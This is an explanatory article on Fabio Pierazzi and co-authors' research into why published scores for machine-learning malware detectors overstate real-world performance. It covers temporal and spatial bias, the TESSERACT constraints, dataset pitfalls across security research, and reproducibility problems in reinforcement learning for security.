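# Fabio Pierazzi on evaluation rigor and reproducibility in machine learning for security

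## What does Pierazzi argue, and where has he argued it?

Fabio Pierazzi is a computer security researcher at University College London. He studies how well machine learning works for security tasks, especially malware detection. He argues that published scores for machine-learning malware detectors often overstate how well they would work in practice, because researchers test them under conditions that never occur in real deployment. Nearly all of the evidence comes from joint papers, and the argument is as much the work of his co-authors, chiefly Lorenzo Cavallaro and Feargus Pendlebury, as his own.

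Pierazzi did his PhD in computer science at the University of Modena from 2014 to 2017 and visited the University of Maryland in 2016. He then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at Royal Holloway, University of London, according to the biography that PRALab, a machine-learning laboratory at the University of Cagliari, posted for his 2022 seminar. By 2022 he was a lecturer at King's College London. In his own profile, Pierazzi (2025) gives his post as Associate Professor in Information Security at UCL.

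### How researchers build and score a detector

Traditional antivirus software looks for signatures, strings of bytes that analysts have found in known malware. A learned detector works from examples instead. *Are Machine Learning Models for Malware Detection Ready for Prime Time?* (Cavallaro, Kinder and colleagues, 2023), a short magazine article that Pierazzi co-wrote, describes a typical academic project. The researchers get malware from an earlier project or a public source, and gather benign software, or goodware, often by scraping an app store. They turn each app into a list of features, such as the permissions it requests or the system functions it calls. Then they train a classifier, a program that adjusts its internal settings until its outputs match the labels "malware" and "goodware" on the examples.

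Those examples make up the training set. The researchers hold back other labelled apps as a test set and compare the classifier's verdicts on them with the known labels. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of the malware that the detector catches. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 apps, 100 of them malware, and the detector raises 90 alarms, of which 80 are right. Precision is 80/90, about 0.89, and recall is 80/100, or 0.80. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

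F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here it is about 0.84. Security researchers prefer it to accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, because a program that never raised an alarm would be 90% accurate on this test set.

The score from a single split into training and test data depends partly on luck, so machine-learning researchers often use k-fold cross-validation. They shuffle the data without regard to the samples' dates and cut them into k equal parts (commonly ten). They then train on all parts but one, test on the part left out, and repeat until every part has been the test set once. The average over the k rounds is steadier than any single result.

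### Why the dates matter

Cross-validation assumes that all samples, including those the model will have to classify in future, are independent draws from one fixed distribution (the i.i.d. assumption). This is roughly true of handwritten digits, which people don't alter to fool a classifier, but malware authors do rewrite their programs to escape detection. S2Lab, the Systems Security Research Lab that Cavallaro leads and Pierazzi is affiliated with, traces much of the difficulty to this arms race. As the data change over time, what the model learned becomes less accurate, a problem called concept drift.

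Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia (2012) described the problem in *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families* before Pierazzi began his doctorate. They observed that earlier researchers who used machine learning to detect malware had assumed a stationary malware population, although malware writers deliberately change their code to evade detection.

When there is drift, the random shuffle in cross-validation causes error. Suppose a new malware family first appears in October 2016. A random split puts some of its samples in the training set and others in the test set, so researchers test the classifier on close relatives of apps it has already learned from. They may also test it on apps from March 2015, which predate the new family. A detector sold in September 2016 would have had no samples of that family to learn from.

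### The Dagstuhl abstract

Pierazzi's clearest statement as sole author is a short abstract from July 2022, "Concept Drift in Machine Learning-based Detection Systems", but he credits six collaborators with the underlying work. It accompanied a talk at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre that hosts week-long computer science seminars. The organisers, Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, published it with the other participants' abstracts in *Security of Machine Learning*.

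Pierazzi writes that security researchers adopted k-fold cross-validation as a best practice "without a deep understanding of the implications of dataset shift". He points to TESSERACT, the evaluation framework that he, Pendlebury and others published in 2019. When researchers train on earlier apps and test on later ones, the performance of even the best classifiers falls quickly. He therefore calls a cross-validated score an "upper bound" on detection performance, one that assumes no drift.

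An early example is *Enabling Fair ML Evaluations for Security*, a conference poster by Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018). They took 50,000 Android apps, 10% of them malware, trained two kinds of classifier on the 25,000 apps from 2015, and tested them month by month on the 25,000 from 2016. For both classifiers, the F1 score from ten-fold cross-validation overstated performance on the later apps. Scores for recognising goodware stayed high, partly because 90% of the apps were goodware, so a program that labelled every app as goodware would still score about 0.95 on that class.

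"Upper bound" is best read as a rule of thumb, since no theorem proves it. In a month when attackers mostly reused old code, a detector could match or slightly exceed its cross-validated score. The main claim is that a shuffled test leaves out drift, so its result cannot show a buyer how quickly the detector's performance will decline.

The rest of the abstract discusses remedies. One is retraining on fresh samples, perhaps with active learning, in which an algorithm picks the new samples whose labels would help the model most. However, Pierazzi calls labelling in security "extremely costly". Another remedy is classification with rejection, in which the system quarantines low-confidence samples for a human analyst instead of classifying them. He concludes that detection performance alone is no longer enough, and that researchers should judge a system on the trade-off between accuracy, labelling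 cost and quarantine cost.

For example, two detectors could both hold an F1 score of 0.90 over a year, even though analysts must label 50 apps a month to keep one current and 5,000 to keep the other current. Their F1 scores alone would make them look equal. Quarantine can mislead even more, because evaluators commonly leave rejected samples out of the score. A developer could then raise F1 by sending every hard case to the analysts. Pendlebury and colleagues built TESSERACT to report the number of quarantined samples alongside the score because manual inspection takes time and a growing quarantine is a sign that the model is ageing.

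Pierazzi doesn't say how to weigh the three quantities against each other, and it is hard to see how he could, because a bank with a large security team can handle more quarantined samples than a small app store can. As a result, his criterion will not always rank two systems. A single F1 score always does, which may be part of why researchers like it. He ends by calling for more research on models that withstand drift, after he and his colleagues had found online learning, which means continuously updating a model as new samples arrive, harder than they first thought.

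### Two senses of "reproducible"

In the 2023 magazine article, Cavallaro, Johannes Kinder, Pendlebury and Pierazzi make the same case to practitioners. They observe that published scores are regularly close to 100%, yet practitioners who try the models find them unreliable and do not trust them as the main line of defence. They present this gap as common knowledge in the field and do not quantify it. They reject the explanation that any technology has some trouble moving out of the laboratory. They argue that if the same model performs so differently in production, the laboratory settings cannot be representative of how people deploy such models.

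They trace the gap to the experiments themselves. Their first example is a "silly" detector that uses no machine learning and labels every app as malware. On a collection that is 95% malware, it has 95% precision, 100% recall and an F1 score of 97%. Pendlebury and colleagues expect 10% of Android apps in the wild to be malware. At that proportion, the same detector still has perfect recall, but its precision drops to 10% and its F1 score to about 18%. Cavallaro and colleagues add two problems of timing. Researchers often collect their malware and goodware from different periods, and random splits let knowledge of the future into training.

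Under the heading "Cannot Reproduce?", Cavallaro and colleagues link all this to the wider reproducibility crisis in science that relies on machine learning. They mean that performance seen in the laboratory often fails to reappear in practice. Usually, a result is called reproducible if another team can rerun the study with the same code and data and get the same numbers. A study can meet that standard but not theirs. For example, if a team publishes its code, its dataset and the exact shuffle it used, anyone can rerun the experiment and get the same inflated score. The reverse can also happen, as when a company runs a realistic but confidential trial that no outsider can check.

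Pierazzi's argument is mainly about whether scores hold up in deployment. His Dagstuhl abstract doesn't mention sharing code or data. His argument connects to rerunning other people's studies through the tool TESSERACT. Pendlebury and colleagues complained in 2018 that researchers used such varied datasets and configurations that nobody could compare published results directly. They wanted a common procedure to make evaluations "comparable and reproducible".

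Their own record on sharing code was mixed for some years. The 2018 poster describes TESSERACT as open source, but readers had to write to Cavallaro to get the code. McFadden, Kan and colleagues (2024) recount in *Impact of "TESSERACT"* that readers had to fill in a request form from August 2019 until January 2024. More than 102 universities, 10 companies and 6 research centres obtained the code this way, so the form was no great barrier. Since 2024 anyone has been able to download it.

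### Papers, talks and a workshop

In computer security, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is often the senior researcher who supervised it. Pierazzi shares first authorship of the 2019 TESSERACT paper with Pendlebury. He is seventh of eight authors on the extended version (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), which opens by saying that F1 scores of up to 0.99 do not mean malware detection is solved.

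Pierazzi is a middle author of *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), a study of recurring pitfalls in security research, with Daniel Arp as first author and Konrad Rieck as last. According to McFadden and colleagues, the project began as a follow-up to TESSERACT. Pierazzi is also a middle author of *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024), a later version for a general computing readership. He has the same position on *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which studies detectors that monitor running programs. More recently, he has been the last, senior author of *Breaking Out from the Tesseract* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025), which reassesses TESSERACT, and of a 2026 study of reinforcement learning in security.

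The Dagstuhl week also led to a position paper with a related complaint, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), on which Pierazzi is fifth of six authors. The paper addresses the gap between academic research on attacks against machine learning and what happens in practice.

Pierazzi certainly gave two further talks. On 7 April 2022 he spoke in the PRALab seminar series on trends and challenges in malware detection. He gave an overview of successful methods for Android, then discussed what keeps industry from adopting them, naming concept drift and attackers who modify the malicious program itself to evade detection. On 19 October 2022, by then deputy head of the cybersecurity group at King's, he returned to Modena to present much the same material. In the seminar announcement, *Trends and Challenges in Machine Learning-based Malware Detection*,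 Pierazzi (2022) promised to cover the "challenges and pitfalls" that hinder industrial use. Cavallaro, rather than Pierazzi, gave the TESSERACT talk, *When the Magic Wears Off* (2019), at the USENIX Enigma conference in January 2019.

Pierazzi has also helped run a venue for this kind of criticism. Pierazzi and Srndic (2022) edited the proceedings of the first Workshop on Robust Malware Analysis (*WoRMA@AsiaCCS 2022*), which met in Nagasaki on 30 May 2022 and included a talk by Gang Wang on detection under concept drift. The workshop was later renamed the Workshop on Rethinking Malware Analysis. Pierazzi organised the 2024 edition with Vera Rimmer and Savino Dambra, and co-chaired the 2025 edition with Rimmer and Simone Aonzo. In their call for papers, the organisers of WoRMA (2025) invited experiments that expose the limits of existing methods and datasets, as well as work on the divide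 between academia and industry. They also strongly encouraged authors to release their software and stressed reproducible results, but required neither for acceptance.

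## How can a test make a malware detector look better than it is?

In the full TESSERACT paper, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) trace inflated scores to two kinds of bias. Temporal bias arises when the training and test apps have dates that could not occur together in real use, as when researchers shuffle the data. Spatial bias arises when the mix of malware and goodware in an experiment differs from the mix that a deployed detector would encounter.

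They propose three constraints to remove both:

1. Every app in the training set must be older than every app in the test set.
2. Within each test period, such as a month, the malware and the goodware must come from the same dates. The same should hold for the training data.
3. The share of malware in the test set must be close to its share in the wild, which they put at about 10% for Android.

They credit the first rule to earlier studies by Allix and colleagues and by Miller and colleagues. The second rule matters because each version of Android adds new system functions. If the malware is older than the goodware, a classifier can score well by learning to tell old apps from new ones, which it can do just by checking whether an app calls a recent function.

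### Why the share of malware matters

Take a detector that catches 90% of malware and raises a false alarm on 1% of goodware. Neither rate depends on how many of the test apps are malicious. Precision does, and so does F1. With 10,000 test apps, the results are:

| Share of malware | Malware caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 of 5,000 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
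| 10% | 900 of 1,000 | 90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 99 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

It is the same detector in every row, but in the last one more than half of its alarms are false.

The F1 of real detectors can fall further than this. In *The Illusion of Success*, Tegegn and Rubin (2026) ran six published detectors on Android apps from 2011 to 2023. Reducing the share of malware from 50% to 10% cut F1 by 19.7% on average, which implies false-alarm rates well above 1%.

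The 10% figure is a rough average. Pendlebury and colleagues had estimates of 6% from a large company (by confidential email), about 8% from a measurement study of app stores, 6–10% from Google, and 18.8% from AndroZoo, a research archive of Android apps. The detector in the table would score 0.88 at 6% malware and 0.93 at 18.8%, so the exact choice within that range matters little.

### A score that includes the decline

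A single F1 score for a two-year test can hide a collapse in the second year. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore compute F1 separately for each test period and combine the results into the Area Under Time, or AUT:

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

Here f(k) is the score in period k and N is the number of periods. Each term averages the scores of two neighbouring periods, which gives the area under the line joining them. If F1 is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive periods, the two terms are 0.8 and 0.6, and AUT is their average, 0.70. A detector that scored 1 in every period would have an AUT of 1.

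AUT doesn't show whether a detector improved or declined over time. A detector that rose from 0.5 to 0.9 would also get 0.70, so readers still need the month-by-month curve. Pendlebury and colleagues planned to use the slope of that curve to distinguish between detectors with similar AUTs.

### The 2019 experiment

They drew 129,728 apps dated from January 2014 to December 2016 from AndroZoo, which the University of Luxembourg maintains by crawling Google Play and other stores. About 10% were malware. They labeled the apps with VirusTotal, which runs each file through many antivirus engines. They counted an app as malware if at least four engines flagged it and as goodware if none did, and they left out apps flagged by one to three engines.

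They tested three published detectors. DREBIN, which Daniel Arp and others published in 2014, checks an app for features such as the permissions it requests, the web addresses it contains and its calls to Android's own functions (API calls), then adds up a learned weight for each feature it finds. MaMaDroid models which system functions tend to call which others. The third, which later papers call DeepDrebin, is a neural network that takes DREBIN's features as input. Pendlebury and colleagues first replicated the baseline results of all three, so errors in their copies of the detectors are unlikely to explain their later findings.

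In ten-fold cross-validation, DREBIN had an F1 score of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When the researchers trained on 2014 and tested on each month of 2015 and 2016, DREBIN had an AUT of 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32. The neural network did about as well as DREBIN in cross-validation but had an AUT of 0.64.

The ranking also changed when Pendlebury and colleagues enforced all three rules. MaMaDroid came last, although its developers had reported F1 scores of up to 0.99, the highest of the three detectors, in a test where 86% of the apps were malware.

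Even when a detector is trained on older apps and tested on newer ones, an unrealistic share of malware can inflate its score. In one such test, with 90% malware in both the training and test data, DREBIN scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96, but labeling every app as malware would have scored 0.95.

The third rule applies only to the test set, because developers can train on whatever mix works best. Training MaMaDroid on 50% malware raised its AUT from 0.32 to 0.53 on the same realistic test.

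These AUTs are for detectors that nobody updated for two years, whereas a company would normally retrain. When the researchers labelled the 1% of apps that DREBIN was least sure about each month and retrained it on them, its AUT rose from 0.58 to 0.71. This required 709 labels. The 0.58 is therefore more useful as a measure of how fast DREBIN ages than as a forecast for a maintained product. Some of the drop in the last three months also reflects a shortage of apps from that period in AndroZoo.

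### What the longer test changed

The extended version, which Kan and colleagues revised in April 2025, covers 259,230 apps and runs to the end of 2018. They dropped MaMaDroid and kept DREBIN and DeepDrebin. DREBIN had an F1 score of 0.85 in cross-validation but an AUT of 0.50 over 48 months, and DeepDrebin had 0.84 and 0.49.

The main finding of 2019 therefore held up. A secondary finding was that the neural network seemed to age better than DREBIN. It still did over the first two years (0.64 against 0.61), but the advantage disappeared over four. In a separate replication, *R+R* (2024), well-tuned simpler models, especially ones based on decision trees, consistently beat neural networks once the researchers had removed duplicate apps.

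Breaking the second rule by taking malware and goodware from different dates makes a result unreliable, but doesn't always inflate the score. In 2019, it had raised DREBIN's score from 0.58 to 0.77. In the longer dataset, it lowered the score from 0.47 to 0.30.

Kan and colleagues also measured how much labelling it takes to keep a detector current. Retraining DREBIN every month on every new app raised its AUT to 0.79, but this requires labelling 201,490 apps over four years, or about 138 a day. They cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 a day. Labelling only the 1% of apps that the detector was most uncertain about took 1,993 labels and brought the AUT to 0.63.

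Kan and colleagues also tested detectors outside Android. One for Windows programs had an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months, and one for PDF files had an AUT of 0.97 over ten weeks. The researchers suggest that malware changes more slowly on those platforms, but acknowledge that the PDF test was too short to establish this. They had no good estimate of the real share of malware in either case, so they kept the proportions in the datasets.

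### Two datasets that obey the rules and disagree

The same group then found that its three constraints were not enough. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2026) compared two Android datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent, in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, the retitled revision of their 2025 paper. Both datasets satisfy the constraints and cover 2014 to 2018. Transcendent comes from Pierazzi's group, and its first three years are the data from the 2019 experiment.

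All five detectors tested did better on the APIGraph dataset than on Transcendent. DREBIN's average yearly AUT was 0.88 on APIGraph and 0.72 on Transcendent. HCC, a newer detector built on DREBIN's features, scored 0.91 and 0.72. A research team could follow every rule and still raise its detector's AUT by almost 0.2 through its choice of dataset.

Chow and colleagues attribute the gap to five factors that the earlier rules leave open:

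- timestamp type, meaning which of an app's several dates the researchers use
- temporal luck, meaning which years they happen to train and test on
- app markets, meaning which stores the apps come from
- VirusTotal threshold, meaning how many antivirus engines must flag an app before it counts as malware
- dataset size

The easiest case to see is a detector that looks better because of the year it was tested on. When DREBIN was trained on one year of the Transcendent dataset and tested on the next, its AUT was 0.71 in 2015, 0.75 in 2016, 0.63 in 2017 and 0.80 in 2018. Each test followed the rules, but a paper that reported only 2018 would make DREBIN look much stronger than one that reported only 2017.

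The choice of period can also change which detector looks best. MalScan, which analyses the network of function calls inside an app, beat DREBIN by 0.83 to 0.80 in 2018 but scored between 0.42 and 0.53 in the other three years. Tegegn and Rubin independently found the same problem. On their AndroZoo data, F1 ranged from 65.1% to 93.5% depending on the period, and every detector beat the others on some measure in at least one period.

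Chow and colleagues propose rolling the training and test windows forward through the data and reporting the mean AUT with its standard deviation. On Transcendent, DREBIN and HCC both have a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.06, so this dataset gives no reason to prefer either. Four yearly results are still few, and the average doesn't show whether next year will look like 2017 or 2018. They therefore ask for the yearly figures as well when two detectors have similar averages.

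### Learning the shop instead of the malware

In APIGraph, nearly all the goodware came from Google Play, while most of the malware came from VirusShare, a malware repository. Apps from one source tend to share traits that have nothing to do with malice, so a classifier can tell malware from goodware by recognising where an app came from. Arp and colleagues first reported this effect in "Dos and Don'ts", as Chow and colleagues acknowledge. The effect is an example of a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the dataset but is irrelevant to the security task.

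To measure how much an app's source can affect a detector's score, Chow and colleagues collected 60,000 apps, half from Google Play and half from other stores, with equal numbers of malware and goodware from each. They trained DREBIN on goodware from Google Play and malware from the other stores. On new apps with the same arrangement, its F1 score was 0.90. When they swapped the stores in the test set, so that the malware came from Google Play and the goodware from elsewhere, the score fell to 0.08. This was worse than flagging every app as malware, which would have scored 0.18.

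The swap is an extreme test that no real detector would face. DREBIN scored 0.78 instead of 0.90 when both classes came from Google Play, which is a better guide to how much published results are inflated. These tests ignored dates because there were too few apps to split by period, so they do not measure the effect of drift.

Chow and colleagues recommend taking malware and goodware from the same store and reporting results for each store separately, but this may not remove every shortcut. Tegegn and Rubin took both the malware and the goodware in their AndroZoo data from Google Play. They also built a classifier that used only an app's package name, the identifier its developer gives it. The classifier was about as accurate as the published detectors, and sometimes more accurate.

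### Dates and labels

The group's advice on which date to use for an app has changed. In 2019 Pendlebury and colleagues used the date stored inside the app file, as AndroZoo's maintainers then recommended. They checked it against VirusTotal's first-seen date for 25,000 apps, and the two always matched. Chow and colleagues now think that both dates are poor guides to when an app reached users. They found that many malicious apps entered AndroZoo years after their internal dates. A researcher who sampled "2015 malware" in 2025 would therefore get a different mix of families from one who did so in 2018.

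Five detectors were trained on apps from 2016 in the Transcendent dataset and tested on apps from the next two years. All five declined more when apps were dated by the day AndroZoo collected them than when they were dated by their internal dates. The earlier experiments may thus have understated drift, though this check covers only one dataset. For Google Play, the median gap between publication and collection is five days, and AndroZoo has recorded the store's own dates since mid-2020. For other stores, researchers have to rely on the collection date, which depends on when the crawler visited.

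Malware that many VirusTotal engines already recognise is likely to be easier to detect, so requiring many detections before labelling a sample as malware can inflate a detector's results. APIGraph required 15 detections and Transcendent four. When Chow and colleagues rebuilt APIGraph with a threshold of two, HCC's AUT fell from 0.84 to 0.77. The threshold made no clear difference on Transcendent. Chow and colleagues recommend two, the lowest value that earlier research had found to give stable labels.

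### A new dataset and a survey

Chow and colleagues then built a dataset from 2021–23 following all their recommendations. Its 196,450 apps all come from Google Play and are dated by upload, and 10% of them are malware. HCC had the best average AUT, 0.46, while DREBIN had 0.43 and the weakest detector 0.27. HCC's score rose to 0.60 with the same amount of malware but much less goodware, which made malware 42% of the apps.

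The result shows that five well-known designs do badly on recent Google Play apps under this procedure. We can't conclude that detectors have got worse since 2018, because the years, stores, dates and threshold all changed together. Chow and colleagues also point out that a lower score alone doesn't mean a dataset is more representative.

They also reviewed 527 papers on Android malware detection and identified 42 datasets. Forty of these broke three or more of the five recommendations. The other two, TESSERACT's own dataset and Transcendent, came from the same group. Only seven of the 42 had been tested on more than one split by date, and more than half mixed apps from different sources. Most of the datasets predate the recommendations, so the violations reflect how little attention these choices had received more than carelessness.

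### How far the rules can be trusted

The 10% share is the most doubtful number. Kan and colleagues warn against treating it as a universal benchmark. Chow and colleagues accept that it may be out of date, but keep it because they lack a better source and want datasets to stay comparable. They say that finding the true figure would require help from industry.

One of their own samples suggests that the share of malware in Google Play could be far lower than 10%. When they drew 26,947 apps from 2021–23 at random, without fixing the proportions, only 206 (less than 1%) were malware. Malware made up 16.3% of AndroZoo as a whole in 2023, but much of it comes from other stores. At the Google Play rate, the detector in the table above would have an F1 score below 0.6. Detector rankings could also change, since false alarms lower the score more when malware is rare. Reporting scores at several malware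 shares would be safer than relying on 10% alone.

Random sampling may also miss rare malware families, as Chow and colleagues acknowledge. They could not correct for this because antivirus companies name families inconsistently and VirusTotal limits how many reports a researcher can request. If rare families are harder to catch, even the new scores are somewhat too high.

So far, the group's only evidence from outside Android is the Windows and PDF tests. Chow and colleagues chose Android because they know of no other field with large, dated archives of both malware and goodware. Researchers can use AndroZoo and now also LAMDA, which has over a million apps. Windows programs have no central store to supply publication dates, and it is hard to get a representative sample of harmless ones. The reasoning behind the first two rules applies in any field where attackers adapt, but the size of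 the effect has to be measured in each.

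## How common are such flaws across security research, and how much do they matter?

Security researchers also use machine learning to spot intruders on a network, find vulnerable code and work out who wrote a program. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues argue that similar flaws appear throughout this work. The shorter version they published in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2024 has the same figures.

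They call a recurring flaw a pitfall and describe ten, grouped by the stage of work in which they arise. The table's last column gives the share of 30 published papers in which the study's reviewers judged each pitfall to be present.

| Stage | Pitfall | What goes wrong | Present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Sampling bias | The data do not resemble what the system would meet in use | 60% |
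| | Label inaccuracy | Some labels are wrong or change over time | 10% |
| Building the system | Data snooping | Training uses information that nobody would have in real use | 57% |
| | Spurious correlations | The model learns quirks of the dataset instead of the task | 20% |
| | Biased parameter selection | Researchers tune settings on the test set | 10% |
| Evaluating it | Inappropriate baseline | Nobody checks whether a simpler method does as well | 20% |
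| | Inappropriate measures | The chosen score hides errors that matter in practice | 33% |
| | Base rate fallacy | Researchers forget that rare attacks make even a low false-alarm rate costly | 10% |
| Deploying it | Lab-only evaluation | Tests leave out the limits and variety of real deployment | 47% |
| | Inappropriate threat model | Researchers ignore attacks on the learning system itself | 17% |

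These figures leave out partial cases. When those are included, sampling bias affects 90% of the papers and data snooping affects 73%. Unsuitable measures, lab-only evaluation and poor threat models each affect more than half.

The rules in TESSERACT deal with special cases of the flaws on this list. Training on future apps is data snooping, and an unrealistic share of malware is sampling bias. But data snooping also includes mistakes unrelated to dates, such as choosing a model's features by looking at the whole dataset before setting the test set aside. Researchers can also snoop by cleaning the test data. Arp and colleagues warn against removing samples with uncertain labels, because a deployed detector has to classify those too. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and their co-authors had removed such samples in TESSERACT.

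### How they chose and judged the papers

Arp and colleagues skimmed papers published at the four leading security conferences from 2011 to 2020 and picked 30 that relied heavily on machine learning. The 30 papers cover eleven topics, from malware and network intrusion to online scams and cheating in computer games.

Two reviewers from a pool of six read each paper independently, then discussed it with a third present who could settle disputes. They gave authors the benefit of the doubt, and counted a pitfall as absent if the authors had corrected for it or narrowed their claims. The group revised its definitions twice, and each time the reviewers went back over the papers they had finished. Before discussion, the reviewers' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.832, where 1 is perfect.

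Every paper had at least three pitfalls, counting partial ones, and their authors discussed the problem in only 22% of cases. The reviewers sometimes could not tell whether a pitfall was present, because a paper did not explain how its authors split the data or tuned the model. Arp and colleagues point out that these omissions also make an experiment harder to repeat.

Arp, Quiring and colleagues say the study is not "a finger-pointing exercise" and that all 30 papers made valuable contributions. In the slides for their conference talk (2022), they add that they found pitfalls in their own work. The 30 papers, each of which has at least three pitfalls, include DREBIN and TESSERACT, the paper that set out the rules for fair malware tests.

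### What happened when they fixed the flaws

Arp and colleagues re-ran published systems in four fields to see how much the pitfalls distort results, which a count can't show. In one field, Android malware, they found the app-store shortcut described earlier.

Their vulnerability study examined VulDeePecker, a neural network that reads short pieces of source code and flags those with memory errors. They trained it on 39,757 snippets, 26% of them vulnerable, and estimated how much each word or symbol contributed to the model's predictions. Brackets, commas and placeholder numbers ranked among the most important, although brackets and commas are common in both safe and vulnerable code.

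They then trained a much simpler classifier that looked only at short runs of neighbouring symbols and had about one-eighteenth as many parameters. When both raised false alarms on 2.9% of the safe snippets, VulDeePecker caught 81.8% of the vulnerable ones and the simple classifier caught 96.3%. This difference barely shows in the area under the ROC curve, a common summary score, which was 0.984 for VulDeePecker and 0.986 for the simple classifier, because it averages over all possible false-alarm rates, including ones too high to be useful.

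This doesn't make the simple classifier a good vulnerability finder, since it may exploit the same quirks. A deeper problem with the data was that VulDeePecker's preprocessing replaced numbers with placeholders and cut every snippet to 50 symbols, which sometimes removed the information needed to tell whether the code was safe.

To study authorship attribution, Arp and colleagues used 1,632 programs by 204 entrants in Google's 2017 programming contest. Many entrants pasted a personal template into every program, including code that the program never used. When the researchers deleted the unused code from the test programs, the accuracy of two leading methods fell by 48%, which shows how heavily the original models relied on the templates. When they also deleted it from the training programs and retrained the models, accuracy was only 6% and 7% below the original. This smaller drop is a better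 estimate of how much the published accuracy was inflated, and it suggests that the methods do detect real differences in style.

The network study concerned Kitsune, a set of neural networks that learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it. Its developers had recorded two hours of traffic on a small network while Mirai, a program that takes over internet-connected devices, spread through it. Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune with a rule from introductory statistics. They counted the packets in each ten-second window and raised an alarm if the count fell outside this range:

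Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1) to Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

Q1 and Q3 are the lower and upper quartiles of the count in clean traffic. With no false alarms, the rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 87.3%.

The rule worked because traffic surged when the recorded attack began and normal activity seemed to stop. On a real network, the attack would probably be a tiny part of the traffic, and counting packets might miss it. Arp and colleagues therefore conclude only that this recording cannot justify a system as complex as Kitsune, which might still be better at detecting other attacks.

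They chose all four fields because they had published in them, and acknowledge that this selection was biased. The case studies show that pitfalls can change a result a great deal, but they don't show how much pitfalls changed the results of the other papers.

### From the sandbox to real computers

Lab-only evaluation is hard to study because few academics have data from real use. Kaya and colleagues, including Pierazzi, obtained about a million records of programs running on the Windows computers of an antivirus company's customers. The company collected the records in more than 100 countries in the first half of 2018, and they cover about 900 malicious programs and 25,000 harmless ones.

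Researchers normally train this kind of detector on records from a sandbox, an isolated system for running malware safely. Kaya and colleagues tested three published designs, setting the alarm threshold so that 1% of goodware caused a false alarm. In sandbox tests, such detectors catch about 95% of malware. On records from real computers, the best sandbox-trained detector caught about 17%. Training on records from real computers raised this to 49%, and further techniques raised it to 52%.

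The researchers trained on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested on later ones, so shuffled dates can't explain the gap. Part of the gap comes from the choice of samples, because the company's earlier checks had already stopped the easy malware and left only the harder cases. When Kaya and colleagues gave their sandbox test a similar mix of samples, detection fell from 95% to about 60%. The 17% is therefore not an estimate of how much malware a complete antivirus product would catch.

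Some malware stops running when it detects a sandbox, which leaves a very short record. A detector trained on such records learns to treat short records as suspicious, but on real computers they are not a sign of malware.

Kaya and colleagues had so few malicious samples that they chose their best models on the test set, which is the biased parameter selection that Arp and colleagues warn about. They acknowledge this and average over the top 20 models to limit the effect. When they chose by sandbox scores instead, the design that had reached 17% caught between 7.5% and 14.2%, so a developer without data from real computers should expect less than 17%. All the records are from 2018 and from one company, so the exact figures may not carry over to current products.

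Researchers can also plan for the wrong attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, while research concentrates on sophisticated mathematical attacks. They admitted they could not prove that real attackers avoid the sophisticated methods. They reported in their talk that of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at the four leading conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a monetary cost for anything.

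### Reinforcement learning

*SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), with Pierazzi as last author, is a similar review of deep reinforcement learning in security. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by taking actions in an environment, usually a simulated one, and adjusting its behaviour according to the rewards and penalties it receives. Researchers use such agents for tasks such as defending networks and testing websites for flaws.

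The team found 1,603 papers and kept 363 that had appeared at highly ranked venues or drawn more than ten citations a year. Of these, 66 fitted the topic. The team checked those 66 for 11 pitfalls, many of which concern the simulated environment. Every paper had at least two, with an average of 5.8. The most common, in 71.2% of papers, was failing to show that the agent's behaviour had settled before training ended.

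Two of the pitfalls make it hard to reproduce a result in the ordinary sense, rather than in deployment:

- Only 31.8% of papers fully reported their hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, such as how strongly the agent reacts to each new experience. Another 31.8% reported none.
- In 57.6% of papers, there was no sign that the researchers had trained the agent more than once or examined how much its results varied.

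A team that doesn't know the settings has to guess them, and a wrong guess can produce a very different agent. Even with the right settings, chance affects training, because the agent starts from random values and explores at random. If the original paper reports a single run, a second team that gets a lower score can't tell whether it made a mistake or the first team was lucky. Publishing the code with its settings and random seed would let others recreate the original run, but it wouldn't show whether that run was typical.

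McFadden and colleagues demonstrated both problems in a simulated company network of 13 computers, where an agent has to keep an attacker away from a critical server. They trained 20 agents with standard hyperparameters, then 20 more for each of three variations that changed a single setting. After 2.5 million training steps, the four groups' average scores differed widely.

They also plotted a 95% confidence interval around each average. After 500,000 steps, one variation would have looked second best of the four if it had scored at the upper end of its interval, although its average ranked lower. A researcher who trained one lucky agent could easily have reported that ranking. The risk is greater than it appears from the plot, because the confidence interval describes the average. With 20 runs, more than half of the individual agents would normally score outside it. Two of the variations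 were also still improving when training ended, so a longer experiment might have ranked them differently.

Another test in the same network changed only who moved first. Agents trained with the defender moving first averaged −17.2 in that order, where zero is the best possible score, but −72.7 when the attacker moved first. Agents trained with the attacker moving first lost much less when the order was switched (−15.8 to −21.0). A real attacker doesn't wait for a turn, so a paper that tested its agent only with the defender moving first could badly overstate how well the agent would defend a network.

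### How much weight the counts can bear

The average of 5.8 counts partial cases the same as full ones. Counting only the full cases in McFadden and colleagues' figures gives about 3.0 per paper.

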